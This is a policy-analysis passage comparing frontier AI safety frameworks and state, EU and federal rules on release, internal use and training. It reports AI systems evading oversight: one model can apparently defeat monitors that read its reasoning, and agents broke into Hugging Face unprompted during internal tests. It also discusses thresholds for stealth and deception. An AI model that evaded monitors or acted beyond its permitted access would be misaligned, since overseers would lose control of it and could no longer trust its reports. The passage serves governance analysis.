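Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) relies mainly on *Critical Capability Levels* (CCLs), at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. Version 3.1, published in April, added *Tracked Capability Levels* (TCLs) for significant but not severe harm.

Google DeepMind uses security measures to protect model weights from theft and tampering, and deployment measures, such as refusals and monitoring, to limit what a model does in use. The table shows the security level, on RAND's scale, that the company recommends at each threshold, and the decisions for which it also requires deployment measures.

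| Threshold | What the model can do | Security | Deployment measures needed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN (tracked) | help people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | no set level | release |
| CBRN (critical) | help the same people enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | release |
| Cyber (critical) | help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ | release |
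| Harmful manipulation (critical, exploratory) | substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, adding harm on a severe scale | 2+ | release |
| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | no set level | release and high-risk internal use |
| AI research acceleration (critical) | has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 | release and high-risk internal use |
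| AI research automation (critical) | do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 | release and high-risk internal use |

Level 2+ is Google DeepMind's own addition to the scale. It starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

Google DeepMind's framework has no threshold that requires deployment measures for further training. The company can keep training a model, however capable it becomes, if the weights are secure enough.

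The security condition could still delay training, since level 4 is meant to stop standard operations by state hacking agencies. But Google DeepMind can meet the condition in other ways. It may judge its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every company had stopped at level 3, each could justify continuing by citing the others' security. Google DeepMind may also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

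Its reason for accepting level 2+ for CBRN is also weak. It argues that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be capable of stealing it, but a more capable group could steal the weights and publish them.

#### High-risk internal use

Google DeepMind requires no extra deployment measures for internal use of models that reach its weapons or hacking thresholds. It thinks that few people can use an unreleased model, and that background checks and access restrictions are enough to stop its employees from misusing one for these purposes.

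It treats AI research differently, because a company can do harm in this area just by using the model itself. If a model has reached one of the last three thresholds in the table, staff need approval before using it for high-risk work, such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems. At the two critical levels, the approval must be based on a safety case. This is one of the clearest rules on internal use in any framework, and it sensibly depends on what employees do with a model as well as how many of them have access to it.

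The rule works only if Google DeepMind knows that a model has reached the threshold. The company promises a full assessment before a new model's first external release, but not before its first high-risk use inside the company, so employees could use the model for research for months before it is fully assessed. Lighter tests after each round of post-training may catch some models that reach the threshold before then. So may *alert thresholds*, which Google DeepMind sets slightly below each CCL to give warning before the next full assessment. The acceleration threshold has the same flaw as OpenAI's speed test, because a model reaches it only after it has accelerated research.

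Outsiders also can't tell who gives the approval, because Google DeepMind assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new version as an improvement overall but says the governance section is thin and the framework still depends on internal judgment.

#### Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026, Google reported that it could not rule out that its model Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for cyber and CBRN and the tracked level for stealth, according to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Google first gave the model to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reports that these defenders and Google's own teams were to get it without the usual restrictions on hacking.

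This fits the framework, which doesn't require models to refuse requests from staff and allows more risk in small, private releases. But it also exposes a gap, because Google DeepMind defines its cyber threshold by what people might do with the model, while the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests were acting without anyone's instructions. At Google, only the stealth threshold would clearly require measures against that kind of accident, and only for uses the company considers high-risk.

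Google built a monitoring system for its agents. Mowshowitz notes that Argon can often defeat monitors that read its reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. He thinks the three leading companies have made reasonable practical decisions so far, but complains that "no one is willing to commit to anything". Companies increasingly run many tests and then make an overall judgment, which he thinks works only where the people in charge take safety seriously.

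### Meta

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, gave the instruction "Do not release" for a "high" model and "Stop" for a "critical" one. A model was critical if it would *uniquely enable* someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If it could not mitigate the risk, Meta wrote, "we will stop development".

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the company's earlier framework in April 2026. The new instructions are "Deploy with mitigations" for models rated high risk and "Develop with Mitigations" for those rated critical. Meta also changed its main test from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe to whether it could "substantially contribute" to one. The new test is easier to meet, because a model only has to be a material factor, not the essential one. Meta's requirements should therefore apply to more models than before, but they are less strict.

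*Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls Meta's new framework "more rigorous". Much of it is, since Meta added a category for loss of control, named the two officials who make the decisions, and promised to publish a report on each major release. The description is harder to defend for the development rule, because Meta removed the words "stop development" from its sentence about critical models whose risks can't be mitigated and left the rest almost unchanged.

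The framework arguably still implies a duty to stop. Elsewhere in it, Meta says it will continue developing a critical model only if it has validated safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". But the table of thresholds requires only that catastrophic risks be "within acceptable levels", which Meta doesn't define.

#### A threshold based on where the harm occurs

Meta's definition of critical is better suited to a development threshold than OpenAI's because it covers cases where continued development could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance during training or while engineers connect the model to tools. For chemical and biological weapons, it counts scenarios in which someone steals the weights, an employee uses the model or the model acts by itself. OpenAI's definition depends on whether a model creates an unprecedented kind of threat. A company that uses Meta's definition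 stops training because training is dangerous, and doesn't have to assume that a more novel weapon is harder to contain.

A model can also be critical if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe and no safeguard would make the planned deployment safe. Meta restricts development in this case for an unusual reason. Protecting such a model would mean giving very few people access to its weights, but active development needs a large team.

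Oddly, Meta's security commitment is weaker for critical-risk models than for high-risk ones. Meta promises protections to prevent theft and tampering for a high-risk model, but only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable" for a critical-risk one. If adequate security is too expensive, the company has a strong reason to stop training, yet under this wording it could keep the model with weaker protection.

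Meta doesn't make clear whether a model it rates high risk needs safeguards before employees can use it. Its glossary lists internal use as a type of deployment, which suggests that it does. But according to the glossary, not every requirement applies to every type, and for chemical and biological risks Meta rules out only external deployment without safeguards. Meta also promises to regularly assess the danger from internal use. It will send summaries to the authorities "as appropriate" but doesn't promise to publish them.

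#### Thresholds with numbers

Meta publishes more of its passing scores than most companies. In cybersecurity, it starts with simple hacking challenges and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that scores at least 75% in any category is provisionally high until it has taken harder tests. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, a model would reach that score when

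$$1 - (1 - p)^{10} = 0.75, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 13\%.$$

This first filter is suitably cautious because even a model that usually fails goes on to the next stage. Meta might then rate it high risk if it breaks through a realistic company network once in ten attempts without setting off an alarm.

Meta's example for biological safeguards is much less cautious. On a set of questions that could help someone make a biological weapon, a model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical jailbreaks, so a jailbroken model could give unsafe answers to up to 60% of the questions and still meet the minimum. Meta calls these figures illustrative and says it may raise them for riskier models. Publishing the figures at least lets outsiders object to them, which they can't do when a company promises only "sufficient" safeguards.

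#### When a company publishes the weights

Meta became known in AI for models whose weights anyone could download, so its framework covers open release in more detail than most. When Meta tests a model intended for open release, it assumes attackers can train the model further, and it does some of that training itself to find out how capable the model could become.

In the invented example of Model H, the yearly chance of an attack is measured on the model without safeguards. Adding safeguards raised the highest tolerable chance from 1 in 400 to 1 in 20. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, so a company that publishes the weights should set its release threshold 20 times lower, at 1 in 400.

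Under Meta's rules, the same model can get different ratings for different kinds of release. For example, it could be rated high as a download and moderate as an app. This makes sense for release, but the hacking tests are least demanding for internal use and continued development, where they matter most for the development threshold. In those cases Meta tests the base model without the tools and supporting software it adds when testing for apps and APIs. Meta's employees can also connect a model to tools, and models were using tools during the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

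Publishing weights also affects other companies' decisions. Google DeepMind and Microsoft both consider what people can already do with models available elsewhere. Once one developer publishes a dangerous model, the others can argue, for as long as copies circulate, that their own releases add little risk.

#### Muse Spark

Meta announced the new framework on April 8, 2026, together with its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, which concluded that the model Muse Spark had probably reached the high level for chemical and biological risks before safeguards. Meta released the model with safeguards. Under the old instruction, it would have had to argue for the first time that safeguards had moved a model out of a category labelled "Do not release", but the new label made this unnecessary.

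In July, Meta could not rule out that the next version had reached the high level in cybersecurity as well. It released that model too, after concluding that safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

The first Muse Spark was proprietary, VentureBeat's *Goodbye, Llama?* reports, unlike Meta's earlier Llama models. Meta could therefore rely on filters that it controlled.

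### Microsoft

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same name as OpenAI's legal document, keeps the four levels that OpenAI abandoned: low, medium, high and critical. Microsoft defines them for CBRN weapons, hacking and *advanced autonomy*, meaning the ability to do expert work alone. In February it added loss of control and harmful manipulation to the list, but it has not yet set levels for them.

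Microsoft can release a model rated low or medium risk. If the rating is high or critical, Microsoft must apply safeguards and test the model again, and can release it only if the new rating is medium or below. This is essentially OpenAI's 2023 release rule and has the same weakness, since a model that refuses in the second test may still be open to jailbreaks. Microsoft's definition of low CBRN risk even includes models that don't respond to questions about such weapons.

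Microsoft applies the same release rule to models it rates high or critical, but secures them differently. It would protect a high-rated model against insiders and most cybercrime groups. It promises its strongest protections for a critical-rated model, but concedes that security practices need further work before they can protect such models effectively.

Some of its critical definitions are broader than OpenAI's. A model is critical if it greatly lowers the barriers for an unskilled person to make a known CBRN weapon. OpenAI moved that case down to High in 2025. For hacking, a model is critical if it gives an unskilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major flaws.

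Microsoft promises that if it finds a risk at any level that it can't sufficiently mitigate, it "will pause development and deployment" until safeguards improve. Reaching the critical level doesn't by itself stop development. The promise is firmer than anything Meta or Google DeepMind now says about stopping, but Microsoft decides whether a risk is sufficiently mitigated, and it could always conclude that a little more work on safeguards will be enough.

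Microsoft's testing schedule suits a development rule better than Google DeepMind's does. Microsoft checks its most advanced models during pretraining, after pretraining, after post-training and before deployment, and at least every six months. These checks measure general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, which Microsoft treats as signs that dangerous ones may follow. If a model does well, Microsoft assesses its dangerous abilities in more depth. The framework has no separate rule for employees' use of a model.

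### Amazon, xAI and a Chinese framework

Amazon has a single set of critical thresholds. When a model crosses one, the team that developed it applies "appropriate safeguards", according to the policy text quoted by METR. xAI's policy differs mainly in using numerical limits on test scores, although it says xAI "may utilize" them. When METR compared the two policies, neither had conditions for halting development.

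In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a framework with two kinds of risk threshold. Yellow lines are early warnings, and red lines mark risks that nobody should tolerate. A model below the yellow lines is in a green zone, where routine deployment is acceptable. Between the yellow and red lines, developers should strengthen safeguards and control who gets access. If a model crosses a red line, they should suspend "development and/or deployment".

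The yellow line therefore works as a release threshold. The red line may not be a development threshold, because a developer could read "and/or" as allowing it to suspend deployment but continue training.

### The rules side by side

The table includes OpenAI and Anthropic for comparison. It shows what each company has written, which may differ from what it does.

| Framework | Before release | Internal use | Further training | Separate development threshold? |
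|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025) | sufficient safeguards at High | sufficient safeguards at Critical; some alignment safeguards for large-scale use at High | security at High; at Critical, a halt until it has specified a standard, then safeguards | yes |
| Anthropic (2026) | a judgment that benefits justify the risks | mostly disclosure | delay only in listed situations that depend on competitors | no |
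| Google DeepMind (2026) | deployment measures and security at every threshold | the same for high-risk uses at the stealth and AI research thresholds; otherwise security | security only | no, but conditions on training |
| Meta (2026) | reduce risk to moderate or lower | unclear at high | at critical, only with validated safeguards | yes |
| Microsoft (2026) | rating of medium or below after safeguards | no separate rule | pause if a risk can't be sufficiently mitigated | no, left to judgment |
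| Amazon and xAI (2025) | safeguards at the threshold | no separate rule found | no condition for halting | no |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI (2025) | stronger safeguards and controlled access above yellow | not separated here | possible suspension above red | unclear |

The differences matter little for a model that can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft would all ask for safeguards before releasing it, and could normally keep training it if they protected the weights.

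The companies differ over how to handle a model that can do all of a company's AI research. OpenAI would have to halt development, at least until it had written its standard. Google DeepMind could continue training if its security was strong enough, but would need a safety case before using the model for research. Meta would analyse whether the model's risk was high or critical, and restrict development only if it was critical. Microsoft would rate the model critical, which requires tighter security and a review before deployment. Anthropic would publish a report on the risks. The companies therefore agree less about this model, the one most likely to be dangerous before release, than about the dangers a released model poses to the public.

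### Two outside comparisons

The twelve policies METR compared in December 2025 show the same emphasis on release. All twelve described safeguards for deployment and eleven described security for the weights, but only eight had conditions for halting development. METR recorded whether a policy contained an element, not how strong it was. It counted Meta's policy among the eight based on the framework that still included "Stop", and it also counted Microsoft's, whose current version has only the general promise to pause.

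Stelling and colleagues tried to measure the strength of twelve frameworks, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They scored each against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The table compares the median with the score of an imaginary company that combined the best practices of all twelve.

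| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |

The large gap in governance scores between companies suggests that most could improve quickly by copying their peers. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit. Risk analysis is a harder problem. Even the highest scores were low, so no company could borrow a good method from another, and a company would need this analysis to show that its thresholds are in the right place.

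Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks' provisions on pausing use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and often don't make clear who makes the final decision. A company can therefore have a development threshold without a firm duty to act when a model crosses it.

The scores predate the rewrites of 2026. Anthropic earned its 34% with a policy that still included the promise to pause.

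Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. Meta now promises to justify each change to its framework in a published log, but the entry for the change from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" includes no reason.

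## What the law requires before training, internal use and release

Each company writes its own framework, so Meta could change "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", and Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. The European Union also regulates the most capable models on its market.

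None of these rules specifies a capability at which training must stop. The EU's guidance comes closest, because under it companies should continue development only if the risk is acceptable, but they can define "acceptable" themselves.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*. According to a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu by the experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance, these duties apply to providers of the most advanced models "on the EU market". A company therefore takes on the duties by placing a model on the market.

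The guidance is a Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Its safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, covers more of a model's life than the Act's trigger suggests. A company that signs it agrees to:

1. divide each major risk into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its current model hasn't reached;
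2. describe the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached so far;
3. decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests missed something or its safeguards fail;
4. proceed with developing, selling or using the model only if the risk is acceptable.

If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must reduce it before proceeding. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and it may have to keep the model off the market or withdraw it. A company that can't make the risk acceptable must also stop development, although the Code doesn't specifically mention halting a training run.

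Under this one standard, acceptability depends on risk, which can be lower before release. A company could therefore be allowed to train a model but not to sell it.

The Code has two weaknesses as a limit on development. First, the company writes its own definition of acceptable risk, although it must justify the definition and show the EU's AI Office its unredacted framework. Second, the Code requires only lighter tests during training, at points the company chooses, and a full assessment before the model goes on the market. A worrying result from the lighter tests can lead to a full assessment earlier, so the limit on development depends largely on how good those tests are.

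### California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Anthropic's offer of Mythos Preview to selected organisations would count as deployment, but giving outside testers access to a model would not.

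A company must publish a report on a new model by the time it deploys the model, but other duties apply earlier. The company's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights, how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that such a model will evade oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A company that rarely assesses this risk will have little to send, and the public can't request the summaries.

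The most important provision may be the requirement that a company follow its own framework, since this makes a voluntary promise legally binding. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. After the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and published its reasons.

A company also chooses which document the duty covers. OpenAI chose its 2026 governance document, so it's unclear whether California can enforce the halt that the separate Preparedness Framework prescribes for Critical models. The state could still act if OpenAI made a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

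Companies have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The term covers only death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody, so a similar attack would probably qualify only under the part about deception, and a company could dispute whether that part applies.

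### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally set a risk threshold for release. It prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The ban did not cover training, and the state removed it, along with a requirement for annual audits, when it amended the law. Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, told Cybersecurity Law Report in *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* that the original duties were "fundamentally different" from transparency rules, which only require a company to describe the risks.

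The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, is much like California's. According to the text published by the New York State Senate, companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

New York also sets a formal condition on training. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company that files it correctly could still train a model of any capability.

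Senator Gounardes's bill in the New York State Senate would require the regulator to set minimum standards for companies' frameworks by July 2028. Public officials could then reject a threshold for being too high. Under the present law, they can object only if a company hasn't described or followed its threshold.

Illinois's SB 315 was signed on July 6, 2026, and takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the law requires regular summaries of the risks from internal use and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an annual independent audit, starting in 2028.

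Under the Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor could not have a financial interest in the company or charge a fee that depends on the result. The auditor could read unredacted documents and would report on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework.

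An audit of this kind checks whether a company followed its own framework, not whether the framework was adequate. A company with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one that once failed to follow a strict framework.

Illinois also does more to help employees raise concerns, which matters for private models because few other people know about them. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that large developers must run an anonymous reporting process, give monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern, and send quarterly summaries to directors.

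### Federal review before release

The federal government's main scheme is voluntary. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed officials to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

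A developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. The order states that it doesn't authorize mandatory licensing of either development or release.

Officials finished the detailed framework by early August but did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites people familiar with the framework, who say it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, and apparently leaves out models with downloadable weights. One of them said neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" had a clear definition. The government reportedly wants models that are nearly ready to launch, not early versions from training.

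Under one reported term that affects internal use, the company would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access during the review. But these limits would end with the review, and a company that doesn't plan to release a model has no reason to begin a review.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the scheme works. Companies don't have to disclose the results or even whether they took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman chose to disclose that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and called the process productive.

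On September 29, Trump and technology executives signed a second voluntary agreement, which does cover training. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee are to check the controls. The agreement has no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish the audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks such a public promise.

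### One model that is never sold

Suppose that in 2028 a large American company trains a frontier model and uses it for its own AI research, much as Anthropic used Model 2. It does some of the work in each of the three states. The company sells other models in Europe and has signed the Code, but it never offers this one to anyone.

| Rules | What applies to the private model | What doesn't apply |
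|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | on its wording, secure the weights, run lighter tests, and continue development or use only if the risk is acceptable | the full assessment and the report to the AI Office that come before a sale |
| California | follow the published framework; send summaries of internal-use assessments; report critical incidents within 15 days | the public report on a newly deployed model |
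| New York | file a disclosure statement before development; follow the framework; send summaries; report incidents within 72 hours | the public report; any ban on unreasonable risk |
| Illinois | much the same as New York, plus an annual audit | the public report |
| Federal schemes | nothing compulsory; monitoring during training if the company signed the September agreement | the review before release |

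The EU entry is the least certain. Signatories to the Code commit to managing risks during development and use, but the Code exists to help them comply with duties that apply to models on the EU market, so the AI Office might struggle to enforce it for a model that never reaches that market. The Office could still learn of the model indirectly, because a company's report on each product must describe how the company plans to develop that product over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

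The states would learn more, but none of them makes permission to keep training depend on what the summaries contain. If the company reported that its model had become very good at evading monitors, it would have met its duty to report. It would then have to stop training only if its own framework required it.

### Whether the law should limit development

One argument for a legal development threshold is that a binding rule would stop all competitors at the same point. Aguirre and Amodei both want governments to be able to stop dangerous training. According to CBS News, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to develop the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is more cautious than calling for an immediate limit, since it implies that the necessary tools don't exist yet.

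Opponents mostly object to licensing in general. The Cato Institute warns that rules imposed before any harm occurs can be too prescriptive and hold back innovation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Nolan that even the voluntary review was becoming a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan also objects to the secrecy, but she supports federal oversight of frontier AI and is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, which would put it under civilian leadership.

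A more specific objection is that training is too early to regulate and too hard to observe. People who favour coordinated limits have supplied much of the evidence for this objection. Pachocki concedes that new abilities are hard to predict, and Anthropic concedes that training runs are easy to hide.

The first half of the objection is weaker than it looks, because the state laws already identify frontier models by something a company can calculate in advance. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. It would reach the legal definition after

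$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^5 \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}.$$

A law could use this figure to determine which developers must test their models during training, and require them to halt training only if the tests showed that a model had a specified ability. The figure would need regular revision. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a company could match today's 10^26-operation model in two years with a ninth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

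A more serious problem is that training is hard to observe. An inspector can check that a company ran its tests and has a safety case, but would have to rely heavily on the company's own staff to judge an unfinished model. Regular audits would help, especially if auditors could question employees and run their own tests, but auditors couldn't find a training run that a company had concealed completely.

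The limited territorial reach of laws is a further problem for the argument from competition. The EU can keep a dangerous model off its market wherever the developer trained it, but it has much less power over a company that trains a model in Texas and uses it only there. New York's law likewise covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, so a strict state limit on training might just move the training elsewhere. A federal limit would stop developers from avoiding the rule by moving to another state, but it would leave Chinese developers free to continue. The argument from competition therefore supports a national limit better than a state one, and an international limit best.
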